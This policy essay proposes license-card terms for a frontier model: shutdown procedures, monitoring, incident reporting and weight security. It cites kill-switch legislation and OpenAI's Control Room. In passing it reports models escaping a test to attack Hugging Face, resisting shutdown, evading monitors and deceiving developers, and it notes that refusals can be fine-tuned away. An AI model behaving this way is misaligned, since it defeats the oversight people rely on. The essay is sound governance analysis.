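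European chemicals law, as Pistillo explains, relaxes some duties for scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. A card could define such a test in a similar way, by limiting the number of copies of the model and requiring isolation from outside systems, whatever the purpose of the research. But OpenAI had believed that its test environment was highly isolated. Before the test starts, the developer should therefore have to show that the isolation holds against a capable model. Outside evaluators and the regulator's own staff should have to meet the same condition.

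Even a well-written card would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, since a model that the company doesn't plan to release might never get a card. In Salvador's scheme, the permission to train would have to include the conditions for early tests.

### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over all three boundaries. It no longer knows who the users are, it cannot see what they ask, and the users choose the tools. Classifiers are separate programs, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but users can often remove that behaviour with fine-tuning.

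The developer cannot recall the weights either. It can delete the file from its own website, but people who have already copied it can share it again. If the regulator suspended the card for Model X, the developer could stop its three data centres within minutes, but thousands of people would still have copies of the 2-terabyte file.

The regulator's only effective decision therefore comes before publication. The card should treat publishing the weights as a separate use, forbidden unless it is listed, and the regulator could set several conditions for listing it:

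- The developer tests the model as a hostile user would run it, with no classifiers, with its refusals trained away and with the best available tools.
- The developer first offers the model as a hosted service for a fixed period, such as six months, so that problems can emerge while it can still withdraw the model.
- The regulator approves one exact file, which anyone can identify by its digital fingerprint, and a later version needs a new decision.
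- The evidence leaves a margin for later improvements in tools.

These conditions would delay some useful releases. Hugging Face could defend itself partly because it had an open model that no supplier could restrict. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender". That is a good reason to allow publication when a model adds little to what attackers can already download, but a weaker one when it would give them a new ability, because defenders can get supervised access to a hosted version and nobody can take back a published one.

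A national regulator would also have little power over weights published abroad. It could not make Z.ai apply for an American card, and people in the United States could still download the weights. But it could require a card from any American company that ran the model as a service for the public, because that company would control the computers and could enforce limits on users and tools.

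## What should the card say about emergency shutdown?

A shutdown clause is useful only while the developer controls the model. The developer of Model X could in principle stop every authorised copy, because all of them run in its own data centres. Salvador's outline of the card mentions a shutdown procedure but not its terms. If the card only required the holder to "be able to shut Model X down in an emergency", the holder and the regulator would have to agree, while the crisis was under way, whether it counted as an emergency, who could decide, how much had to stop, and what a hospital should use until the service came back.

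### Stopping less than the whole model

Many emergencies will not call for a full shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew on cybersecurity practice to describe five kinds of measure that a company could take after releasing a model:

- restricting users, by blocking some people or by keeping access only for an approved list;
- limiting how often people or programs can use the model;
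- restricting capabilities, for example by filtering answers or reducing what an agent may do alone;
- restricting uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools;
- shutting the model down, which ranges from withdrawing it from sale to cutting the power or destroying it.

Smaller measures harm customers less, so a company can use them earlier, as a precaution. In one of the paper's two fictional cases, a company raises its limit on requests per hour. Agents that used to stall become practical, and people use them to destabilise a small country's government and to look for computer chip trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services.

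The second case ends in a full shutdown. The weights of another company's model leak, and attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the first company's filters faster than its engineers can repair them. The first company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because the leaked model could also help attackers break into those customers' accounts.

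The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but its central phrase appears in a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would have officials consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" when they write shutdown rules. For Model X, the card should list what the developer must be able to stop separately: one agent's job, one customer's account, one function such as web browsing, all agents, or the whole model. The developer has to build these controls before it needs them, as Anthropic's cut-off of every user in June showed.

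### How a stop works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system, which the company had described earlier that month in *Control Room*, tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models, including jobs that train and test agents.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the job's model. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software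 stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Some shutdowns need no human decision. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a good trigger because the event is easy to define and should never happen. O'Brien and colleagues recommended automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly, and manual ones for problems that the software misses or that need careful thought.

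Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so shutdown must not depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's design meets this requirement because the software that refuses requests is separate from the model. The card for Model X could also require that the model's agents have no access to the computers that control shutdown.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning it refuses all requests if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. In research, this loses some working time, but in a public service it would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage affecting 100 million conversations a day. The card could therefore require Model X's agents to fail closed, while conversations continue for an hour under a simpler backup control.

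The 35-second figure is only a partial guide for Model X because it applies to research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the services its customers use. It also measures only how soon the model stops producing output. Programs that an agent has already started on other computers may keep running, and payments the agent has sent will still go through. A stop for Model X should therefore also cancel the agents' passwords and end any programs they have started.

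### Timing the whole chain

A fast halt helps little if nobody notices the problem. Suppose a fault affects all 10,000 of Model X's agents, each of which acts once every ten seconds, for a total of 1,000 actions a second. The developer takes an hour to detect the fault and ten minutes to decide what to do, then halts the agents as quickly as OpenAI's system would.

| Stage | Time | Actions taken | Share of the total |
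|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 hour | 3,600,000 | 85.0% |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 600,000 | 14.2% |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 35,000 | 0.8% |
| Whole chain | 70 minutes 35 seconds | 4,235,000 | 100% |

The agents take about 4.2 million actions, under 1 per cent of them during the halt. An instantaneous halt would prevent 35,000 actions, while detecting the fault one minute sooner would prevent 60,000.

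These figures are illustrative, and many of the actions might be harmless. If the fault affected only one agent, that agent would act about 420 times in the same period, but the proportions would be the same. They show why a card that required only a halt within one minute of an order would miss most of the risk. The developer could comply and still let the agents act 4.2 million times.

The time limit on the card should therefore cover the whole period from the first sign that monitoring should have caught to the last action by an affected agent. A ten-minute limit would cap the total at 600,000 actions, about a seventh of the figure in the table. The developer could not meet that limit if its staff spent ten minutes on the decision alone. It would have to let software pause the agents first and have a person review the pause afterwards.

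Some automatic pauses will be false alarms, and stopping 10,000 agents by mistake is expensive. The developer can reduce the cost by preserving the agents' work during a pause, so that they can resume where they stopped if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

In a real incident, the developer may not know when the fault began until it has studied its records. The card should require the developer to work out the times afterwards and report each stage separately, so that the regulator can see where the delay arose. The card's monitoring terms should cover how the developer detects a fault.

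### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argued that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

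The bill has not become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would make rules requiring companies to be able to do four things: stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The department could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside structured testing:

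- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the company loses control of the system, which then pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

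A company that broke the shutdown rules, for example by lacking the required capability, would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which is about $1.4 million a day. The $20 million maximum would be nearly 15 times what the smallest such company earned from the system each day, but about 15 per cent of the daily amount for a company that earned a hundred times as much.

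The bill is a useful source for a card's shutdown terms, especially because it provides for partial measures. But four of its provisions would leave gaps.

The revenue test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would exempt a new model that earned nothing that year, even though its first weeks on sale may be when its developer knows least about how people will use it. Officials could change the definition by rule. A card would avoid the problem because it would apply from the first day.

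The bill's exception for testing might exclude the incident that prompted the bill, since Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. The bill defines one form of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exception ended when the models escaped. To avoid this ambiguity, a shutdown clause for Model X should explicitly apply whenever the model acts outside its permitted environment, whatever the purpose of the exercise.

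An emergency order also requires an incident to have happened already. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in its guidance on what companies must be able to do. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because they demonstrated it without causing any harm. The requirement would have protected Anthropic from the June directive, but it would also stop the government from acting on strong evidence of a more serious bypass. A card could allow a short, partial suspension on evidence of serious risk and require stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

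Finally, the bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for carrying out an order. The company must save its records, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable". It would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might not know that an order was needed.

### Who may order a stop

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That is a reasonable check on a powerful order, but the consultation is unlikely to finish in ten minutes. The developer's own software and staff must therefore stop the model first. The regulator's power matters most when the developer refuses to act, or when the regulator has information that the developer lacks.

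A developer has reasons to delay an emergency shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues mention lost revenue, damage to its reputation, legal claims, and the risk of losing customers to a less cautious competitor. They recommend a clear owner for the whole process, such as a security team that works around the clock. The card for Model X could require a duty officer at all hours who may stop any part of the service without asking a senior manager. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the developer's contracts should also tell customers that it may stop the service, so the officer need not worry about a breach of contract.

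The terms for Model X might look like this. The times are illustrative and cover the whole chain, except that the time for a regulator's order is counted from when the order arrives.

| What stops | Example of a trigger | Who may order it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's job | The agent tries to use a forbidden tool | Monitoring software | 1 minute |
| One customer's account | Several of the customer's agents attack outside systems | Monitoring software or the duty officer | 5 minutes |
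| All 10,000 agents | Agents in several accounts evade their monitors | Monitoring software, the duty officer or the regulator | 10 minutes |
| One function for all agents | Web browsing causes the same minor fault in unrelated accounts | The duty officer or the regulator | 30 minutes |
| The whole model | Users in many places get dangerous help in conversations, and smaller measures fail | The duty officer or the regulator | 1 hour, including the move to a fallback |

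The regulator also needs a secure way to deliver a shutdown order. Otherwise a criminal could forge one and shut down the service, or a real order could go unread. In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to require secure channels for such orders. The House of Commons had not considered his amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, by 3 June 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

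Sobel's amendment would let a minister shut down either an AI system or an entire data centre. Shutting down a data centre could affect much more than the model, because the centre may also run unrelated services, such as a hospital's records system. It might still be necessary if the developer could no longer control the model any other way. Model X's card should make it the last step, after the developer or the regulator has tried to stop the model itself.

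### Hospitals, utilities and sudden withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues warned that suddenly shutting down a model could cost lives or do serious economic damage in some industries. Earlier withdrawals were easier. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta removed Galactica after three days because it invented facts. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

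Model X would be harder to withdraw. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' notes, and a water company might use its agents to schedule repairs. If the service stopped without warning, hospital staff would have to read the notes themselves, and an agent might leave a repair order half finished. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this continuity problem as a concern for businesses under the Lieu and Moran bill.

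The usual reply is that the developer can withdraw the service in stages. It could stop the agents but keep conversations running, move critical customers to an older model, and leave staff to handle whatever that model could not. The bill requires officials writing the rules to consider backup systems, earlier versions, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Staged withdrawal would help a great deal if the fault were confined to one function. If a flaw in web browsing made the agents dangerous, the hospital could still use the model to summarise its notes. Staged withdrawal would help much less if the fault were in the model itself, because an older version might share it. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that a company might have to withdraw earlier versions too. Their leaked-model case also shows that exempting critical customers gives attackers a reason to break into those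 customers' accounts.

For a fallback to work during an emergency shutdown, the developer of Model X would need enough computing power to run the older model for everyone it switched over, and customers would need to check that their software worked with that model. The card would also have to list the fallback model in advance.

The harm from sudden withdrawal is a strong reason not to make full shutdown the first response, but a weak reason not to have the power at all. A hospital that cannot function without Model X is also at risk from an ordinary power failure or a broken network. The card could allow the developer to serve hospitals and utilities only if they have shown they can work safely without the model for, say, 24 hours. Many hospitals will use Model X through another company's product, so the developer would have to include this condition in its contracts with those companies.

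Even with these preparations, a shutdown could hurt someone. The duty officer should weigh that harm against the harm of waiting. The card can make this decision easier by listing which services stop last.

### Confirmation, drills and restart

The bill would require the company to confirm that it had complied with an order. The department would then check by auditing the company, examining its data or visiting its sites. The card should also define "stopped". For Model X, it could mean that no data centre is producing output for the affected jobs, that the agents' passwords no longer work, and that no program the agents started is still running. The developer could send the regulator an automatic record of the first two within minutes. Confirming the third would take longer because some of the programs might be on customers' computers.

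The card should require the developer to preserve the model's weights and operating data after an emergency shutdown, as the bill would. O'Brien and colleagues included deleting a model among the possible forms of shutdown, but investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. The card should therefore allow deletion only after the investigation and with the regulator's consent.

The bill does not require drills, but Sobel's amendment would require regular emergency exercises to check that a data centre can receive an order safely and carry it out. A drill for Model X should also test detection, since detection takes most of the time. Four times a year, the regulator could plant a harmless fault in a few agents without telling the duty staff, for example by making the agents contact a forbidden website that the regulator controls. The regulator would know exactly when the fault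 began, so it could time the whole response. A separate exercise could stop one data centre at a time and move its customers to the fallback.

A failed drill should have a consequence, as a failed test does at a nuclear reactor. Under the bill, a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is sensible for a late form, but it could let a company operate for a month with a broken kill switch. If Model X's stop mechanism failed a drill, the card could give the developer four hours to repair it or suspend the agents.

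The terms for restarting need as much care, because the June directive gave Anthropic no written conditions to meet. The Lieu and Moran bill offers an appeal but no restart conditions. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

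Sobel's amendment deals with the restart more directly. It would require a data centre's operator to report the incident and take measures to prevent another before resuming operations. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the company should also test the repair, perhaps with outsiders certifying the result, and that some models should stay offline until an independent review approved their return.

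After a serious incident, the card for Model X could require the developer to identify the cause, repair it, and repeat the test that exposed it while an independent evaluator watches. The developer could then run 100 agents on the first day, 1,000 on the second and all 10,000 on the third, as long as the fault did not reappear. After a false alarm, the duty officer should be able to restart the service at once and record the reason. A regulator's shutdown order should lapse after 72 hours unless the regulator has given the developer its reasons and a written list of what must change.

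## What monitoring and reporting should the card require?

Detection took most of the time in the shutdown example, so the card needs monitoring terms as precise as its shutdown times. *Certified Safe* sets no figures for monitoring, incident reports or repeated tests.

Monitoring Model X could mean screening conversations for abuse, watching how the model itself behaves, studying its effects on society, or repeating the capability tests. If the card only required the developer to "monitor Model X", the developer could comply by doing just the cheapest of these.

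### Four jobs and their records

The table lists suggested terms for Model X. The ten-year period for test records comes from the EU's Code of Practice, and the other periods are illustrative.

| Job | What to record | Who records it | How long to keep it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for abuse | Flagged requests and answers, the account, and the reviewer's decision | The developer | 30 days for ordinary conversations, two years for confirmed abuse | The developer's reviewers; the regulator gets totals and anonymous samples |
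| Watching the model's conduct | The agents' actions, use of tools and written reasoning | The developer, with an outsider checking a sample | One year | The developer's safety staff, the outside monitor and the regulator |
| Measuring effects on society | Totals for each type of use, complaints and survey results | Independent researchers, partly from the developer's totals | Indefinitely, once stripped of personal details | Everyone |
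| Repeating capability tests | The model version, tools, settings, scores and sample transcripts | The developer and outside evaluators | Ten years after release | The regulator in full, the public in summary |

Screening for abuse looks for users who want something harmful, so it would miss an agent that switched off a log to finish an innocent task faster. The evidence would be in the agent's actions and perhaps in its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists hidden chains of thought as an example of what to monitor, since outsiders usually cannot see them.

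Effects on society seldom show up in a single conversation. Suppose Model X gave slightly worse advice about debt to people who wrote in poor English. No monitor would flag any of the answers, and only a comparison across many users would reveal the difference. The developer also doesn't know what happens to people after they use the model. The Code suggests regular discussions with affected groups and support for academic research, and the card could go further by requiring the developer to give researchers the aggregate data they need.

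The Code requires a developer to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and the report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, but it may not know whether the capabilities have changed until it repeats the tests. The card for Model X should therefore require the tests every six months regardless, and its terms on model changes should specify which results reopen the approval.

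Existing record-keeping rules mostly concern documents. Under the Code, developers keep incident records for at least five years. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require developers to keep any text they redact from a published safety document for five years. None of these periods applies to ordinary conversations.

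One good reason to keep some of those conversations for a while is that, as the Code warns, information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of it. The 30 days in the table match how long Anthropic kept customers' data for Fable 5. That would be too short to reconstruct a crime planned over three months, but a longer period would mean storing far more private material about people who had done nothing wrong.

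### Why a detection rate is not enough

Suppose Model X has 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the harmful conversations would find 99 of the 100 that occur each day.

Now suppose the monitor also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations by mistake. With almost 100 million harmless conversations a day, that makes about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,000 is real. If a person needs three minutes to review each flag, the developer needs about 5,000 hours of review a day, or roughly 715 reviewers working seven hours each.

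When a test looks for something very rare, even a small error rate among the harmless cases produces far more false alarms than real finds. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

The usual remedy is a second, slower monitor that checks only what the first one flagged. Suppose this second monitor keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms.

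| | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found, out of 100 | 99 | 94 |
| False alarms a day | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Reviewers needed | About 715 | About 8 |

With the second monitor, the developer misses five more harmful conversations a day but needs only about 1 per cent as many staff. This may well be worthwhile, since a tired reviewer who sees 999 false alarms for every real case will probably miss some real ones too. But the second monitor may do worse than this if it resembles the first, because two models trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes. If one wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the other may too.

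A card that set only a detection rate would allow absurd results. The developer could reach 100 per cent by flagging every conversation, or it could reach 99 per cent and leave the flags unread for a month. The card should set four figures:

- the lowest acceptable detection rate for each serious type of harm;
- the highest acceptable share of harmless conversations that the monitors flag;
- the longest time a flag may wait for review;
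- the share of flags that people review, including a random sample of those the second monitor dismissed.

To measure the detection rate, the regulator would have to plant conversations that it already knows are harmful. If the first monitor misses one harmful conversation among 100 million conversations of all kinds, the developer is very unlikely to find it by reading a random sample. If the regulator planted 300 examples of one type of harm and the monitors caught them all, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate for examples of that kind was at least 99 per cent. Real criminals may write differently from the regulator's testers, so the regulator would need to replace the examples often.

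The same arithmetic applies to agents. If each of the 10,000 agents acts once every ten seconds, as in the shutdown example, they take 86.4 million actions a day. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly stop each agent between eight and nine times a day. If every stop lasted ten minutes, the agents would lose about 6 per cent of their working time. Customers would complain, and the developer would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. If the card set both a detection rate and a false-alarm limit, the developer would have to improve the monitor instead.

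### Privacy

Privacy is the main objection to monitoring on this scale. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. With a single monitor, the developer's reviewers would read more than 36 million harmless conversations a year. Someone with a question about suicide may not ask it if they expect a stranger to read it.

Courts, police forces and thieves also have reasons to want stored conversations. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new logs ended that September. If a card required the developer of Model X to keep every conversation for five years, the developer would accumulate more than 180 billion of them.

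One partial answer is aggregate analysis, in which developers study patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them individually. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described Anthropic's version in *Clio* (2024). A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It classified more than 10 per cent of a million real conversations as web and mobile app development and more than 7 per cent as education. It also exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.

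OpenAI has published similar work. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify messages so that no researcher read them. They found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in the year to June 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count, but even a rough figure is useful to a regulator and doesn't identify any users.

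These methods work well for studying effects on society but badly for finding rare abuse, because a rule that hides small groups would also hide 100 harmful conversations scattered among 100 million. To find those, a person or program still has to look at individual conversations.

The card can limit who reads users' conversations. Software could screen every conversation, and a person would see one only if both monitors had flagged it or it was part of the small random check, with names and contact details removed. The developer would log each time an employee opened a conversation. The regulator would normally receive totals and anonymous samples, and would see an identified user's record only after a reportable incident or with a court order. The Code of Practice similarly lists "privacy-preserving logging" among its examples of monitoring methods.

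Users would still lose some privacy under these terms. A hospital or a law firm might reasonably refuse to let the developer keep anything. The card could allow this for customers who run their own approved monitor, but the developer would then depend on those customers to report what they find.

### Company monitors and outside monitors

The developer has to do the live monitoring, because only it can see every request as it arrives and stop an agent within minutes. But the commercial pressures that could delay a shutdown also give it reasons not to search thoroughly for problems. Companies' own monitors have missed misconduct by their models. An outside monitor has less to lose from finding a problem, but usually sees less and learns of problems later.

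The EU's Code gives outsiders fairly strong rights to test a model after release. Unless the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, that version's chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

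These rights have two limits. The Code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators without giving a number, so a developer could argue that one is enough. Evaluators also get access to the model but not to records of how people use it, so they could find that Model X can deceive a monitor but not whether any of its 10,000 agents did so last week.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation with access to unredacted materials and records "at any time", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. That is quick for an auditor but far too slow to replace the developer's own monitoring, since the illustrative shutdown terms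 for Model X allow ten minutes to stop all the agents.

The developer would also be the verifier's customer, and a verifier that finds too much may lose the contract. To address this, the bill would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. A deployment card could deal with the problem more directly by letting the regulator choose the outside monitor for Model X and charge the developer for the work.

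The outside monitor should mainly check the developer's monitoring rather than duplicate it. It could plant the test examples, recalculate the error rates, and examine a random sample of agents' records each week. For agents, it could also receive a copy of every serious alert when the developer's staff do, so that nobody at the company could quietly close one. Giving more outsiders access to sensitive records would increase the risk of leaks, so the card should require them to view the records on a secure system that prevents copying.

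### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The legal texts differ in how long a developer has to report and in when that period begins. The New York deadlines apply from January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
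| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
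| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| Both state laws | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the risk |

The Code also covers cases where the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, possibly because an attack can spread to new victims while officials wait.

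The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on incident reporting by frontier developers. A federal bill from Representative Moran, who also co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases.

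New York's starting point is the best of these for Model X's card. If the reporting deadline ran only from the developer's formal determination, the developer could gain time by delaying the meeting where it would make one.

### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline is of little use if the definition of a reportable incident leaves out the event. California and New York define four kinds of critical safety incident in almost identical terms. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The second is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, only if this results in death or bodily injury. The third is loss of control over a model, on the same condition. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or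 monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a thief copies Model X's weights on Monday and has hurt nobody by Friday. Read literally, neither state's law requires the developer to report the theft. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days.

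The attack on Hugging Face would probably also fall outside the two state definitions because nobody was injured, unless officials decided that the models had deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader. According to the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it covers theft of weights, loss of control and deception of the developer, whether or not anyone is hurt. Revisions in November 2026 reportedly added near misses.

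Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters and can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails completely. The Code of Practice requires a developer to include relevant data on near misses when it reports a serious incident, and a near miss can oblige the developer to update its report on the model. However, the Code sets no separate deadline for reporting a near miss.

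The card needs to define a near miss without overwhelming the regulator with reports. If every harmful conversation the monitors caught counted as a near miss, the developer of Model X would send about 100 reports a day. The card could instead define a near miss as an event that got past at least one safeguard and was stopped only by the last one remaining. The developer would report each near miss individually and send monthly totals for the other harmful conversations that the monitors caught.

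Companies may also hide near misses if reporting them could lead to punishment. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes through a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. The Code offers weaker protection by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. A card could promise that the regulator would not fine the developer for a near miss reported on time, unless the developer caused it deliberately or ignored an earlier warning.

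Model X's card could therefore require a first notice within 24 hours for stolen weights, loss of control, or deception that defeated a monitor, whether or not anyone was hurt. The notice need only identify the model version, the time, the suspected event and the steps taken so far. A fuller account could follow within 15 days. Both states exempt such reports from public-records requests, and New York's new office will publish anonymous totals every year from 2028. The card could use the same arrangement, except that the developer should directly tell any people or organisations that the incident harmed.

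All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company can delay them by leaving its alerts unread. Starting the clock at every flag would be unworkable when most flags are false alarms. The card could instead start it when the time allowed for reviewing a flag runs out, even if nobody has opened the flag.

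## What security should the card require where the model is served?

Reporting stolen weights promptly does not get them back, so the card also needs security terms for the data centres. *Certified Safe* allows for such terms but does not specify how strict they should be.

### Why serving is harder than storage

If the developer were only storing Model X, it could encrypt the weights, lock the drive in a vault and keep it off every network, but serving the model means giving up most of that protection. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, explains that accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, often have to load the weights again for each word or part of a word they produce. The weights therefore stay in fast memory beside the chips for as long as the service runs.

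A popular service needs many copies of the model. If each of Model X's 100 million daily conversations needs about 86 seconds of writing, the model is writing about 100,000 answers at any moment. If one copy can write 500 answers at once, the developer needs 200 copies in memory, spread over three data centres.

Those machines may belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers and sometimes divides one accelerator among several. Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data kept private, the developer wants its weights protected, and the cloud company has to guard its machines against harmful code from either. Hardware in the largest centres also fails daily, sometimes hourly, so people need regular access to the equipment. And the developer can't disconnect the site, because it has to send out answers all day.

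### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual yardstick. It defines five levels of protection, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. RAND listed measures for each level after interviewing about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

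| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what a serving site needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud data centre, encrypted weights and a record of who opens them |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Guards, logged visitors, weights kept only on servers, and a security test by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Machines shared with no other organisation, two locked doors or guard posts on every route in, and only narrow, reviewed ways for software to use the weights |
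| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A physically separate area for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, and a ban on phones and laptops nearby |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards, supervision of everyone inside, and weights held on an isolated network or in sealed devices that can run the model but never release it |

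The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but they disagreed about the top two. Some believed level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a card listed only "level 3", regulators would know which kind of attacker the security must stop but not what counts as a pass, so the card also needs a list of tests.

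Better lists are being developed. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop included talks on a RAND standard for level 3, a framework for AI data centres from the Commerce Department's AI centre, and a standard for level 5. But that month, Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends overlays, which are lists of additions to security standards that companies already follow. Overlays would be quicker to write than a new standard, and inspectors would already know most of the requirements.

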